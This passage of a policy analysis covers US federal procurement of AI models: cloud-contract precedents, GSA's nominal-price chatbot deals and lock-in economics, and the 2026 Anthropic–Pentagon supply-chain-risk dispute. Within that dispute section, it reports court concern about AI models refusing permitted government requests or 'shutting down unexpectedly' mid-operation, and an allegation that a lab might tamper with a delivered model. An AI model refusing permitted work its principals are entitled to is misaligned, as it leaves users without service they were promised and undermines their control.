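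In December 2025, however, the Navy announced what it called competitive orders for Google and Oracle (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*). It later placed orders with all four companies through one central office, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. JWCC kept four companies available, but there is little sign that they regularly competed on price for systems that one of them already ran.

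### Which precedents carry over to AI

The government would have paid the full cost of developing a second F-35 engine, about $6 billion. When the Pentagon signed with four AI labs in 2025, it committed less than $8 million. Investors and commercial customers had already paid to develop the labs' models, and would keep doing so whether or not the government bought any. Splitting federal orders also doesn't make a lab much less efficient, because those orders are a small part of its sales.

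The strongest objections to splitting weapons contracts are therefore much weaker here. Gansler and colleagues make the same point about military equipment generally, calling products with commercial equivalents "prime candidates" for two suppliers because the additional cost would be minimal.

But commercial customers may also reduce the benefit of a second supplier. Gansler and colleagues observe that in most private markets, a buyer can choose one firm and still get the advantages of competition, because close substitutes exist, the firm has other customers to satisfy and the contract is fairly short. In their comparison, the costs of seven types of airliner ended up 16% below the starting point on average, while those of ten military aircraft rose by 46%. The comparison is rough, since air forces ask for newer technology and change their minds more often. An ordinary chatbot is more like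 the airliner, and a version built for classified networks is more like the military aircraft, so a second lab could make the most difference to the price of the classified version.

Adding a second lab costs the government extra for integration, testing and security clearance. Suppose these cost an agency $5 million a year, and competition lowers its AI prices by 10%. The agency would need to spend more than $50 million a year on AI before the second lab paid for itself through lower prices alone. Most offices don't spend nearly that much, so they would need either another reason to add a lab, such as having a backup, or a way to share the cost with other agencies.

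Governments should not use the percentages from the missile studies to forecast savings on AI. In many of those programmes, two firms built the same missile from the same drawings, so the military could move orders between them without changing anything else. Two labs' models are not interchangeable in that way. The F-16 engine purchases are a better guide, because the Air Force bought two different engines, paid to make the aircraft compatible with both, and changed each company's share according to what it offered.

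Changing the shares also helps with the bidding problem in Anton and Yao's model. Labs have less reason to bid low if they know the government wants several suppliers and will give each a comfortable share of the work. An agency can restore some of the pressure to bid low by promising only access, as JWCC did with its $100,000 guarantees, and making the labs compete for the work.

NASA's experience applies less to office software, because officials can try a commercial model before they buy it, whereas nobody could try Starliner in 2014. But they can't try a classified deployment that a lab hasn't built yet, and a good public model doesn't prove that the lab can deliver the classified deployment on time. Hiring two labs for that work would protect the government much as hiring SpaceX protected NASA.

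Of these past awards, JWCC is the most comparable to buying frontier AI. The Pentagon was buying existing commercial services, its extra costs came mainly from integration, and it had four capable companies under contract. Even so, only one company bid on work that was built around that company's cloud. Agencies that build their software around one lab's model should also expect single bids, however many labs are on the contract.

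The Pentagon is trying to address this in its next cloud contract. In September 2026 it invited offers for a ten-year successor with a ceiling of $21.6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). It wants to add companies to the current four (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). The more useful change may be a requirement that suppliers let the military move its data and applications elsewhere in standard formats. The Naval Sea Systems Command has a similar aim. In its justification for giving Microsoft another three years, it said it would start packaging its software in ways less tied to Microsoft, which should make it easier to move work between clouds.

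## Nominal-price deals and the cost of changing supplier

An agency can become tied to a supplier while paying it almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA began offering federal agencies the leading labs' chat products at nominal prices under OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide terms directly with technology companies. An agency could have ChatGPT or Claude for $1 a year and Google's Gemini for 47 cents, and xAI soon offered Grok for 42 cents. Each price covered a whole agency, so a department with 80,000 employees paid the same as a commission with 80. (GSA's website now writes "SI" where it used to write "AI", but it is selling the same kind of product.)

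The agencies got the business versions of these products. OpenAI's deal was for ChatGPT Enterprise, and Google's deal also took 20% off the list price of its cloud services. The $1 deals left out API access, which OpenAI and Anthropic sell separately. An employee could ask Claude to summarise a report at no extra cost, but an agency that wanted to build Claude into its case-management software had to pay for API access. The cheap deals therefore did more to get employees used to a product than to get agencies to build software around one lab.

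Agencies took up the deals quickly. In May 2026 a GSA official counted more than 120 orders, which had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). But GSA did not say how many of those people had logged in. OpenAI said it had over a million users of its own, including people in state and local government.

### The Ask Sage protests

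Ask Sage, the company behind the Army's multi-model workspace, asked GAO to stop the ChatGPT and Claude deals within days of GSA announcing them. Its main arguments, recorded in GAO's decision on ChatGPT, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), were that an unlimited licence for $1 was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked locking agencies in and would hinder later competition. Ask Sage also said that ChatGPT Enterprise did not meet federal security requirements.

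The company's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, also argued in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that procurement rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. He accepted that the government may negotiate volume discounts.

Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome, since it sells AI to the same agencies and could hardly match a price of $1. GAO never considered whether its arguments were right. GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract rather than awarding a new one, and GAO does not normally review such changes. The contract was with Carahsoft, a reseller that offers the products of more than 300 companies and had sold ChatGPT to agencies since June 2024. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only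 an actual or prospective bidder can use that exception. Ask Sage did not qualify because it was just one of Carahsoft's suppliers.

GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 because Ask Sage lacked the right kind of contract. Carahsoft did hold the contract, but it was selling the discounted products and had little reason to complain. GAO also turned away a company over the Navy's cloud orders for a similar reason. Chaillan said agencies would end up locked in and taxpayers would lose billions, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The December rulings did not cover a third protest that Ask Sage had filed against the Gemini deal on much the same grounds, which Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported.

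The security complaint is weaker now than when Ask Sage made its protest. At that time, OpenAI was not listed in the marketplace of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services, but OpenAI's 2026 renewal covers models in FedRAMP-authorised environments. The complaint about lock-in could not be tested until the cheap deals ran out.

### From a dollar a year to a bill for usage

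The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals were all due to end on 30 September 2026. In August GSA was still not answering FedScoop's questions about what would replace them. By late November, GSA listed these terms:

| Product | Original price | Current terms | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 per agency | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
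| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, also has a deal at 25 cents per agency until March 2027.

OpenAI reached a deal first, on 10 September. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies pay no platform fee and don't have to commit to any spending. OpenAI is also waiving a monthly fee of $15 per user, which would total $180,000 a year for an agency with 1,000 users. The deal includes training and half-price access to parts of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. State, local and tribal governments can use the deal too, which brings the number of eligible people to about 23 million.

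Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then moved to usage pricing as well. Google has extended its original price twice. Its first extension ran out on Sunday 15 November, and the second appeared on GSA's website the following Tuesday (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Under usage pricing, an agency pays for the tokens that a model reads and writes. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Costs are hard to predict because two employees who each ask one question can run up very different bills. Asking how to spell a name uses a few dozen tokens, while asking about a 300-page contract uses more than 100,000. An agent that rereads the contract at every step of a task may use millions.

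The analyst firm Gartner blames part of the problem on the sellers, saying they don't make clear how they count and bill tokens, FedScoop reported. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, said a small group of heavy users can account for most of the cost. Suppose 950 of an agency's 1,000 employees each use $5 worth of tokens a month, while the other 50 run agents and use $400 worth each. The monthly bill is $24,750, and the 50 heavy users account for 81% of it. If another 50 employees start running agents, the bill rises 80% to $44,500, even though the agency has hired nobody and the price per token hasn't changed.

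A company can absorb a surprise like that more easily than a federal agency, which cannot legally spend more than Congress has given it. GSA advises agencies to limit usage and review it regularly. A limit protects the budget, but employees who reach a monthly limit in the third week lose the tool for the rest of the month unless a manager finds more money.

### Why a cheap first year can be expensive

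The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer set out the theory behind such offers in a 2007 survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*. When customers find it costly to change supplier, companies compete hard to sign them up, often at a loss. Once customers are tied in, companies charge them more, by an amount that depends on the switching cost.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 users. The normal price is $300 per user a year, and moving to another supplier would cost $200 per user in retraining and lost time. One lab offers the first year for $1 in total. In the second year, switching would cost the agency $300 per user for the new product plus $200 for the move, so the lab can charge up to $500 per user before the agency would save money by leaving.

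| Total cost after | Normal price | $1, then $500 per user |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | $300,000 | $1 |
| 2 years | $600,000 | $500,001 |
| 3 years | $900,000 | $1,000,001 |
| 4 years | $1,200,000 | $1,500,001 |

The agency saves almost $300 per user in the first year and overpays by $200 in each later year, so the offer leaves it ahead for 2.5 years (1 + 300/200) and behind after that. If the switching cost were only $50, the lab could charge no more than $350, and the agency would be ahead for seven years.

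These figures assume that the agency decides one year at a time. The $200 is a one-off cost, so an agency planning two years ahead would leave, because staying would cost $1,000 per user and leaving $800. To keep it, the lab could charge no more than an average of $400 per user a year. Three years would then cost $800,001, which is still less than the normal price. However far ahead the agency plans, the lab can add the switching cost to its price only once, and the agency saved more than that in the first year.

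But planning ahead only helps if the agency can rely on the other supplier's price. If the agency expects that supplier to raise its price to $500 right after the switch, switching brings no lasting benefit. Federal agencies also get most of their money a year at a time, which makes them more likely to accept the $500 price.

Introductory offers from rivals help the agency too. If a second lab also offered a first year for $1, the agency could switch for little more than the $200 cost of the move, so the first lab could not charge more than about $200 per user, which is less than the normal price. The agency could save a lot this way, at least until the labs stopped making such offers.

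Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can make up for high prices later. But they think switching costs more often weaken competition overall, because a company with many tied customers may prefer to charge them more rather than cut prices to win new ones. They favour policies that make products compatible, so that customers can leave more easily.

### The federal rule on buying-in

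American procurement officials have long known about this tactic and call it "buying-in". Under section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal rulebook for purchasing, a company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later. It might raise the price after winning the contract, or get follow-on contracts at artificially high prices.

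The rule allows low offers, but officials must try to stop the company from recovering its losses through later contract changes or through follow-on contracts whose prices they set by examining costs. They should also seek a price at the outset for as much of the programme as practical, for example by signing a multiyear contract or agreeing the price of optional extra years.

The $1 deals clearly fit the first part of the definition. A lab pays for computing whenever a government employee uses its model, and $1 cannot have covered a busy agency's use for a year. Whether the deals fit the second part depends on what the labs intended, and they may have had other reasons to give their products away, such as gaining political goodwill or keeping a rival out. The rule is also weak for commercial software, because officials usually judge its price against the market instead of the seller's costs.

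The advice to agree on later prices at the outset is more useful, but the public terms of the deals did not follow it. In August 2026, with weeks left on the deals, customers would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price, according to Carahsoft's page for it. Carahsoft's ChatGPT page mentioned tiered prices based on the number of users. Its Claude page gave no renewal terms, only the date access would end.

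### Tillipman's warning and GSA's defence

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who questioned HHS's award to Anthropic, had warned about these deals in a March 2026 paper. Tillipman argued that the nominal price makes adoption seem exciting and safe, while the real costs arrive later. Agencies would probably still be technically able to leave, but their employees would get used to one product, save their projects in it and arrange their work around it, and agencies might lose the in-house ability to do without it. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, and told a George Mason University webinar that losing the projects in a personal Claude account would be cause to weep.

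Behavioural lock-in also makes it harder for an agency to stop paying. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency cancels a popular chatbot to save money, some employees will probably keep using it through personal accounts, which will create a security problem.

Tillipman warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," so most of the proposed remedies have to come before adoption, while the lab still wants the customer. An agency should get a binding price for the period after the promotion, limit how far a trial can spread, and track which work depends on the product. GSA should require every lab in OneGov to publish its post-promotion terms in the same format.

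GSA sees OneGov as a source of bargaining power. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing service, told the same webinar that agencies that buy separately duplicate work, end up with different terms and lose the advantage of the government's size. She said OneGov had saved $1.6 billion. By September, GSA put the savings at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees.

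That is $400 per employee. If GSA calculated the savings by comparing the nominal prices with list prices, the figure includes subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. An agency that gets 10,000 subscriptions for $1, and would otherwise have paid for 1,000, has saved only the price of 1,000. The $1.4 billion also covers only the promotional period, so it doesn't show whether agencies will pay more later.

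The renewals are a better test of Tillipman's prediction, which so far looks too pessimistic on price. In the worked example, a lab charges tied customers well above the normal price. OpenAI and Anthropic are charging agencies well below their list prices for more than two years, and neither requires a minimum purchase. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that the price would not stay at $1 but would at least be transparent. The main terms are now public, and agencies can use them to plan for more than one budget year.

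The discounts may have come more from competition among the labs than from GSA's bargaining. A large buyer usually gets a discount by promising a large order, and GSA promised none. But any agency unhappy with OpenAI's or Anthropic's new terms could buy Gemini for 47 cents. If competition explains the discounts, they could be smaller next time, when Google may no longer be offering Gemini at a nominal price.

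A percentage discount protects an agency less than a fixed price. The announced discounts are 50% or 40% off whatever the lab charges, so a lab that doubled its list price would double the agency's price too. A larger discount also doesn't always mean a lower price. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. If the government discounts apply to both models, an agency gets 40% off Fable and 50% off Astra, so it pays 48% of Astra's list price for Fable (0.8 × 0.6) and 50% for Astra. The agency would still have to check how many tokens each model needs for the same job.

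Tillipman predicted more accurately what would happen inside agencies. Shortly before GSA announced its new agreement with Anthropic, HHS declared that only Claude would meet its needs, even though it had products from two labs. That probably weakened GSA's bargaining position. The labs and GSA also left agencies little time to consider alternatives. OpenAI's new terms came 20 days before its old deal expired, and Anthropic's came four days before. Google's second extension became public only after the previous one had lapsed. An agency can't retrain thousands of employees in 20 days, so in practice most had to accept the new terms or go without.

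### Several cheap deals at once

The labs all offered nominal prices in the same year, so an agency could sign up with every one of them for less than $4. Whether doing so avoids lock-in depends on who in the agency uses which lab's product.

Suppose the agency with 1,000 users has products from three labs, and a third of its employees settle on each. Each employee is used to only one product, and moving that employee to another still costs $200. Each lab can therefore charge the agency up to $500 for each employee who uses its product, so the agency could end up paying the same total as it would with a single supplier. It would also have three renewals to negotiate.

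The agency is in a better position if each employee regularly uses two products. If that cut the cost of switching suppliers from $200 to $50, the most that either lab could charge would fall from $500 to $350. The agency would avoid paying up to $150 per user a year, which could justify giving each user a couple of hours' training. But employees are unlikely to learn a second chatbot to improve the agency's negotiating position, so a manager would have to arrange it, for instance by giving teams a different default model one week a month.

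The new pricing, with usage charges and no minimum, makes it easier to keep a second supplier. An agency that sends a tenth of its questions to a second lab pays each lab only for the questions it sends there. Per-user pricing makes this harder. At $300 per user, a second licence for everyone would double the bill from $300,000 to $600,000, however little they used it. If Google moves Gemini to a per-user price after February 2027, as Carahsoft's page indicated, Gemini may become the most expensive of the three to keep as a second choice.

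Cheap deals may also drive out companies that help agencies switch. Commercial platforms that carry several labs' models, such as Ask Sage's, must compete with the nominal prices, as USAi does. Ask Sage was protecting its business when it protested, but agencies may need such companies when the nominal prices end.

The two labs' discounts also end at about the same time. OpenAI's runs out on 31 December 2028 and Anthropic's in January 2029, so an agency that uses one lab and keeps the other in reserve could face new prices from both. A new president takes office on 20 January 2029, so GSA's leaders may change during the negotiations. GSA could avoid much of this difficulty by settling one of the renewals a year early.

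### Rules meant to keep an exit open

In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to guard against lock-in when buying AI. Agencies should seek contract terms that let them take their data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to pass on what a successor would need to know, and make prices clear. GSA lists the memorandum among the policies that OneGov supports. But the memorandum's requirements applied to new solicitations from about the start of October 2025, and GSA had made the first $1 deals in August by amending an existing contract.

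GSA then began writing a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and was strict about portability. It would have required suppliers to use open data formats and avoid technology that made the government dependent on them. Suppliers would also have had to let agencies export their documents, conversation histories and custom knowledge bases in a form complete enough to rebuild in another system.

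That draft also covered a switch that agencies can't avoid, when a lab retires a model for a newer one. The supplier would have had to make reasonable efforts to keep both models available for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. Even 30 days is tight, because an agency with 50 AI workflows would have to test more than two of them every working day.

After industry objected, GSA issued a narrower draft in June. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the draft still required export in open or standard formats and documented APIs, and it added a requirement for 30 days' notice before a supplier replaced a model. But it exempted AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained. That was a large gap, because an employee who uses a model inside a word processor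 can't easily change the model without changing the software.

GSA released the final clause at the end of September 2026. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use at once and withdraw later. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts in a 6 November update. Individual contracting officers decide whether to add it to other existing contracts.

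The final version covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which closes much of the gap in the June draft. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a lab can't remove the protections by having an employee click to accept its terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes since June and mentions none to the export requirements, which suggests that they remain. Suppliers must report within seven days any change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate, and the government can suspend its use of a model at any time.

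If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, it can recover some of the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a nominal-price order of 47 cents, the limit would be about 12 cents. An agency that leaves for a better or cheaper model has to pay the whole cost itself.

Export rules also address only part of the switching cost. Suppose $50 of the $200 per user in the earlier example goes on moving files and $150 on the time employees lose learning a new product. Perfect portability would remove the $50 and lower the most a lab could charge from $500 to $450. The remaining $150 is Tillipman's behavioural lock-in, which a clause about data formats would do little to reduce.

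The clause may limit what a lab knows about how agencies use its products. Barbaccia expected the labs to base their renewal prices on how agencies had used the products during the promotion. That could make prices fairer, but the usage data could also reveal which agencies would struggle to leave. The March draft would have barred suppliers from using government data in their sales and pricing decisions. The final clause defines "government usage context", which includes records that reveal an agency's workloads or methods. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test, welcomed it in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Still, a lab that charges by the token must know how many tokens each agency uses, and that number alone is a fair guide to how much the agency depends on the lab.

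Strict terms can also reduce the number of suppliers willing to sell. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft and that other companies warned they might have to seek government work outside GSA. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still thought in October that parts of the final clause could discourage technology companies. Some of this is ordinary lobbying, but an agency gains little from the right to move its data if the lab it would move to no longer sells to the government.

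Open-weight models could give agencies another way to leave a supplier, as more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that NVIDIA submitted to GSA. Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass its foreign-control requirements on to developers of models that publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but this exemption doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. Most leading open-weight models publish only their weights, and the best of these are Chinese, so a federal agency that wanted to leave an American lab would probably have to choose another American lab or accept a weaker model.

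## Does competition among labs give the state leverage?

An agency can benefit from being able to leave a lab even if it never does, because the lab has to offer terms good enough to keep it. The better the agency's outside option, meaning its best alternative if negotiations fail, the better those terms must be. For most agencies that alternative is another lab's model, and switching to it costs money.

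### How much a lab can demand

Suppose a rival lab would charge an agency $20 million for next year. The current lab's model does work worth $20 million more than the rival's would, and changing over would cost $30 million. The most the current lab can charge before the agency would do better by leaving is:

maximum price = rival's price + value of the lead + switching cost

The maximum is 20 + 20 + 30, or $70 million. If the agency has already connected the rival's model to its systems and trained its staff, switching might cost only $5 million, and the maximum falls to $45 million. The agency has gained $25 million of bargaining power by preparing, even though the rival is no cheaper or better than before.

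The same sum limits how much a lab's rules can cost the agency. If the lab charges $25 million, its restrictions on use can cost the agency another $45 million before leaving makes sense, or only $20 million once the rival is ready. Suppose one restriction has a 1% chance each year of making a $3 billion operation fail, an expected cost of $30 million a year. The agency would leave over that restriction only if it had a rival ready.

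Switching labs helps an agency only if a rival would allow the use that its current lab forbids, but one capable rival is enough. If each lab has a 70% chance of refusing, an agency with one possible supplier has a 30% chance of getting agreement. With four labs that decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Labs watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, a government with more labs to ask is more likely to get its terms accepted, whether or not those terms are wise.

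Labs also have outside options, mainly their other customers. A lab will drop a restriction only if it would rather do that than lose the contract, so a government with excellent alternatives may still fail to change the lab's mind.

### Anthropic's two limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test of whether competition among labs gives the state leverage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on the main events.

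Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Military users worked under looser rules than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

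In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about the staff portal GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy, telling officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

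Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence, to get Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

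Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for those that already depended on it to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

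Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, whose memo gave the justification for it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

That period ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. By then eight other companies had agreed to supply the classified networks.

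It is less clear how well the replacements work. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. They cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but those reports were from March, so they don't contradict Michael's figure. His figure measures only how much work had moved, so it doesn't show how well the new models do that work.

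### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts. The courts disagreed.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for military systems, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did officials retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
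| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to object? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

In California, Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, which said that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute this, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other lab's model. It argued instead that Anthropic could not be trusted, because it might tamper with a future version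 before delivering it.

The D.C. Circuit heard the other challenge, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out their reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. In their view, the president and the secretary had to decide how to balance the risks.

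Katsas was particularly worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, manipulate it or extract data from it. She wrote that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

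The worry about refusals is reasonable. A lab can train a model to decline certain requests, and the model will keep declining them after delivery, even if the contract permits them. A commander might discover this at a critical moment. But the example that Lin examined came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation. This evidence could justify replacing Claude in some systems, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic might sabotage them.

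On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

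On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. The D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless it also reverses this ruling, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, while civilian agencies can still buy it.

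### Rival models and legal force

The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without a supply chain designation. Lin's first order, in March, expressly left it free to move to other labs, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used law instead. Rival models let the Pentagon leave, and the law also let it threaten Anthropic's business with everyone else.

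The second threat was much larger. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was capped at $200 million over two years, so losing it could cost at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times as large. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

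Yet neither threat made Anthropic give up its last two restrictions. The Pentagon had got the company to drop most of the others through ordinary negotiation before Hegseth set his deadline. Amodei thought that giving up the last two would defeat the purpose he and his colleagues had founded the company for, and a threat to revenue may not be enough to change a position like that.

The threats may have had more effect on other companies. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other labs and contractors. It is hard to know how well this worked, because Hegseth had said before the designation that the Pentagon's other vendors did not share Anthropic's concerns. If so, competition had already given him suppliers willing to accept his terms. But when eight companies made their classified-network agreements in May, they had all seen what happened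 to Anthropic.

Companies also reacted to a broader ban than the one the government defended in court. Hegseth had told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In the meantime, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Trade groups told Lin that their members were ending contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude.

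This kind of pressure could eventually weaken the competition that the Pentagon relies on. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain. If refusing a contract term can lead to that designation, some companies may decide not to sell to the military at all, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer other suppliers to turn to in its next dispute.

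If the Pentagon had had a second model ready, it would have been less tempted to make legal threats. In February it had no second model on its classified networks, so switching would have been difficult and it could not credibly threaten to leave the next day. With one in place, Hegseth could have let Anthropic's contract lapse and moved the work. The military would have lost Claude's abilities but avoided most of the litigation and the disruption to contractors.

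Competition among labs also gives the Pentagon little leverage over the companies between it and the labs. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The system holds the data and the tools that turn the data into target recommendations. The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven within months. Replacing Maven itself would be much harder, so Palantir could demand a higher price or stricter terms even if a dozen labs were competing to supply Maven's models.

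European governments would have less legal power over a lab in a similar dispute. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence, Constantin notes, so a European lab that refused a military use would rely on its contract and would not face a designation like Anthropic's. The government would have to persuade the lab or find another.

### The Pentagon as a customer

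The labs' other customers also limit the Pentagon's leverage as a buyer. Its 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are capped at a combined $400 million. By July 2026, the two companies were bringing in revenue at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). At that rate, they would take in $400 million in about a day and a half.

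The Pentagon committed about $4 million to the two companies at signing, or roughly 20 minutes of their combined sales. Dawson and colleagues counted $7.2 billion in federal AI commitments by 2026. Most of that money goes to other companies, but even all of it would equal only about 7% of the two companies' annualised revenue.

These comparisons leave out classified work, sales through middlemen, and the value of military approval, which may reassure banks and foreign governments. Military disapproval can be damaging. Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, told the courts that the designation had harmed its reputation.

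Still, a lab can afford to lose the Pentagon's direct business, which weakens the hope that a government can use its orders to shape how frontier AI develops. Losing a dispute over terms could bankrupt a company that earns most of its revenue from the military, but it would only slightly slow growth at OpenAI or Anthropic. Concentrating all the Pentagon's spending on one lab would not change this much, since all four awards total $800 million, only about three days of the two leading labs' sales.

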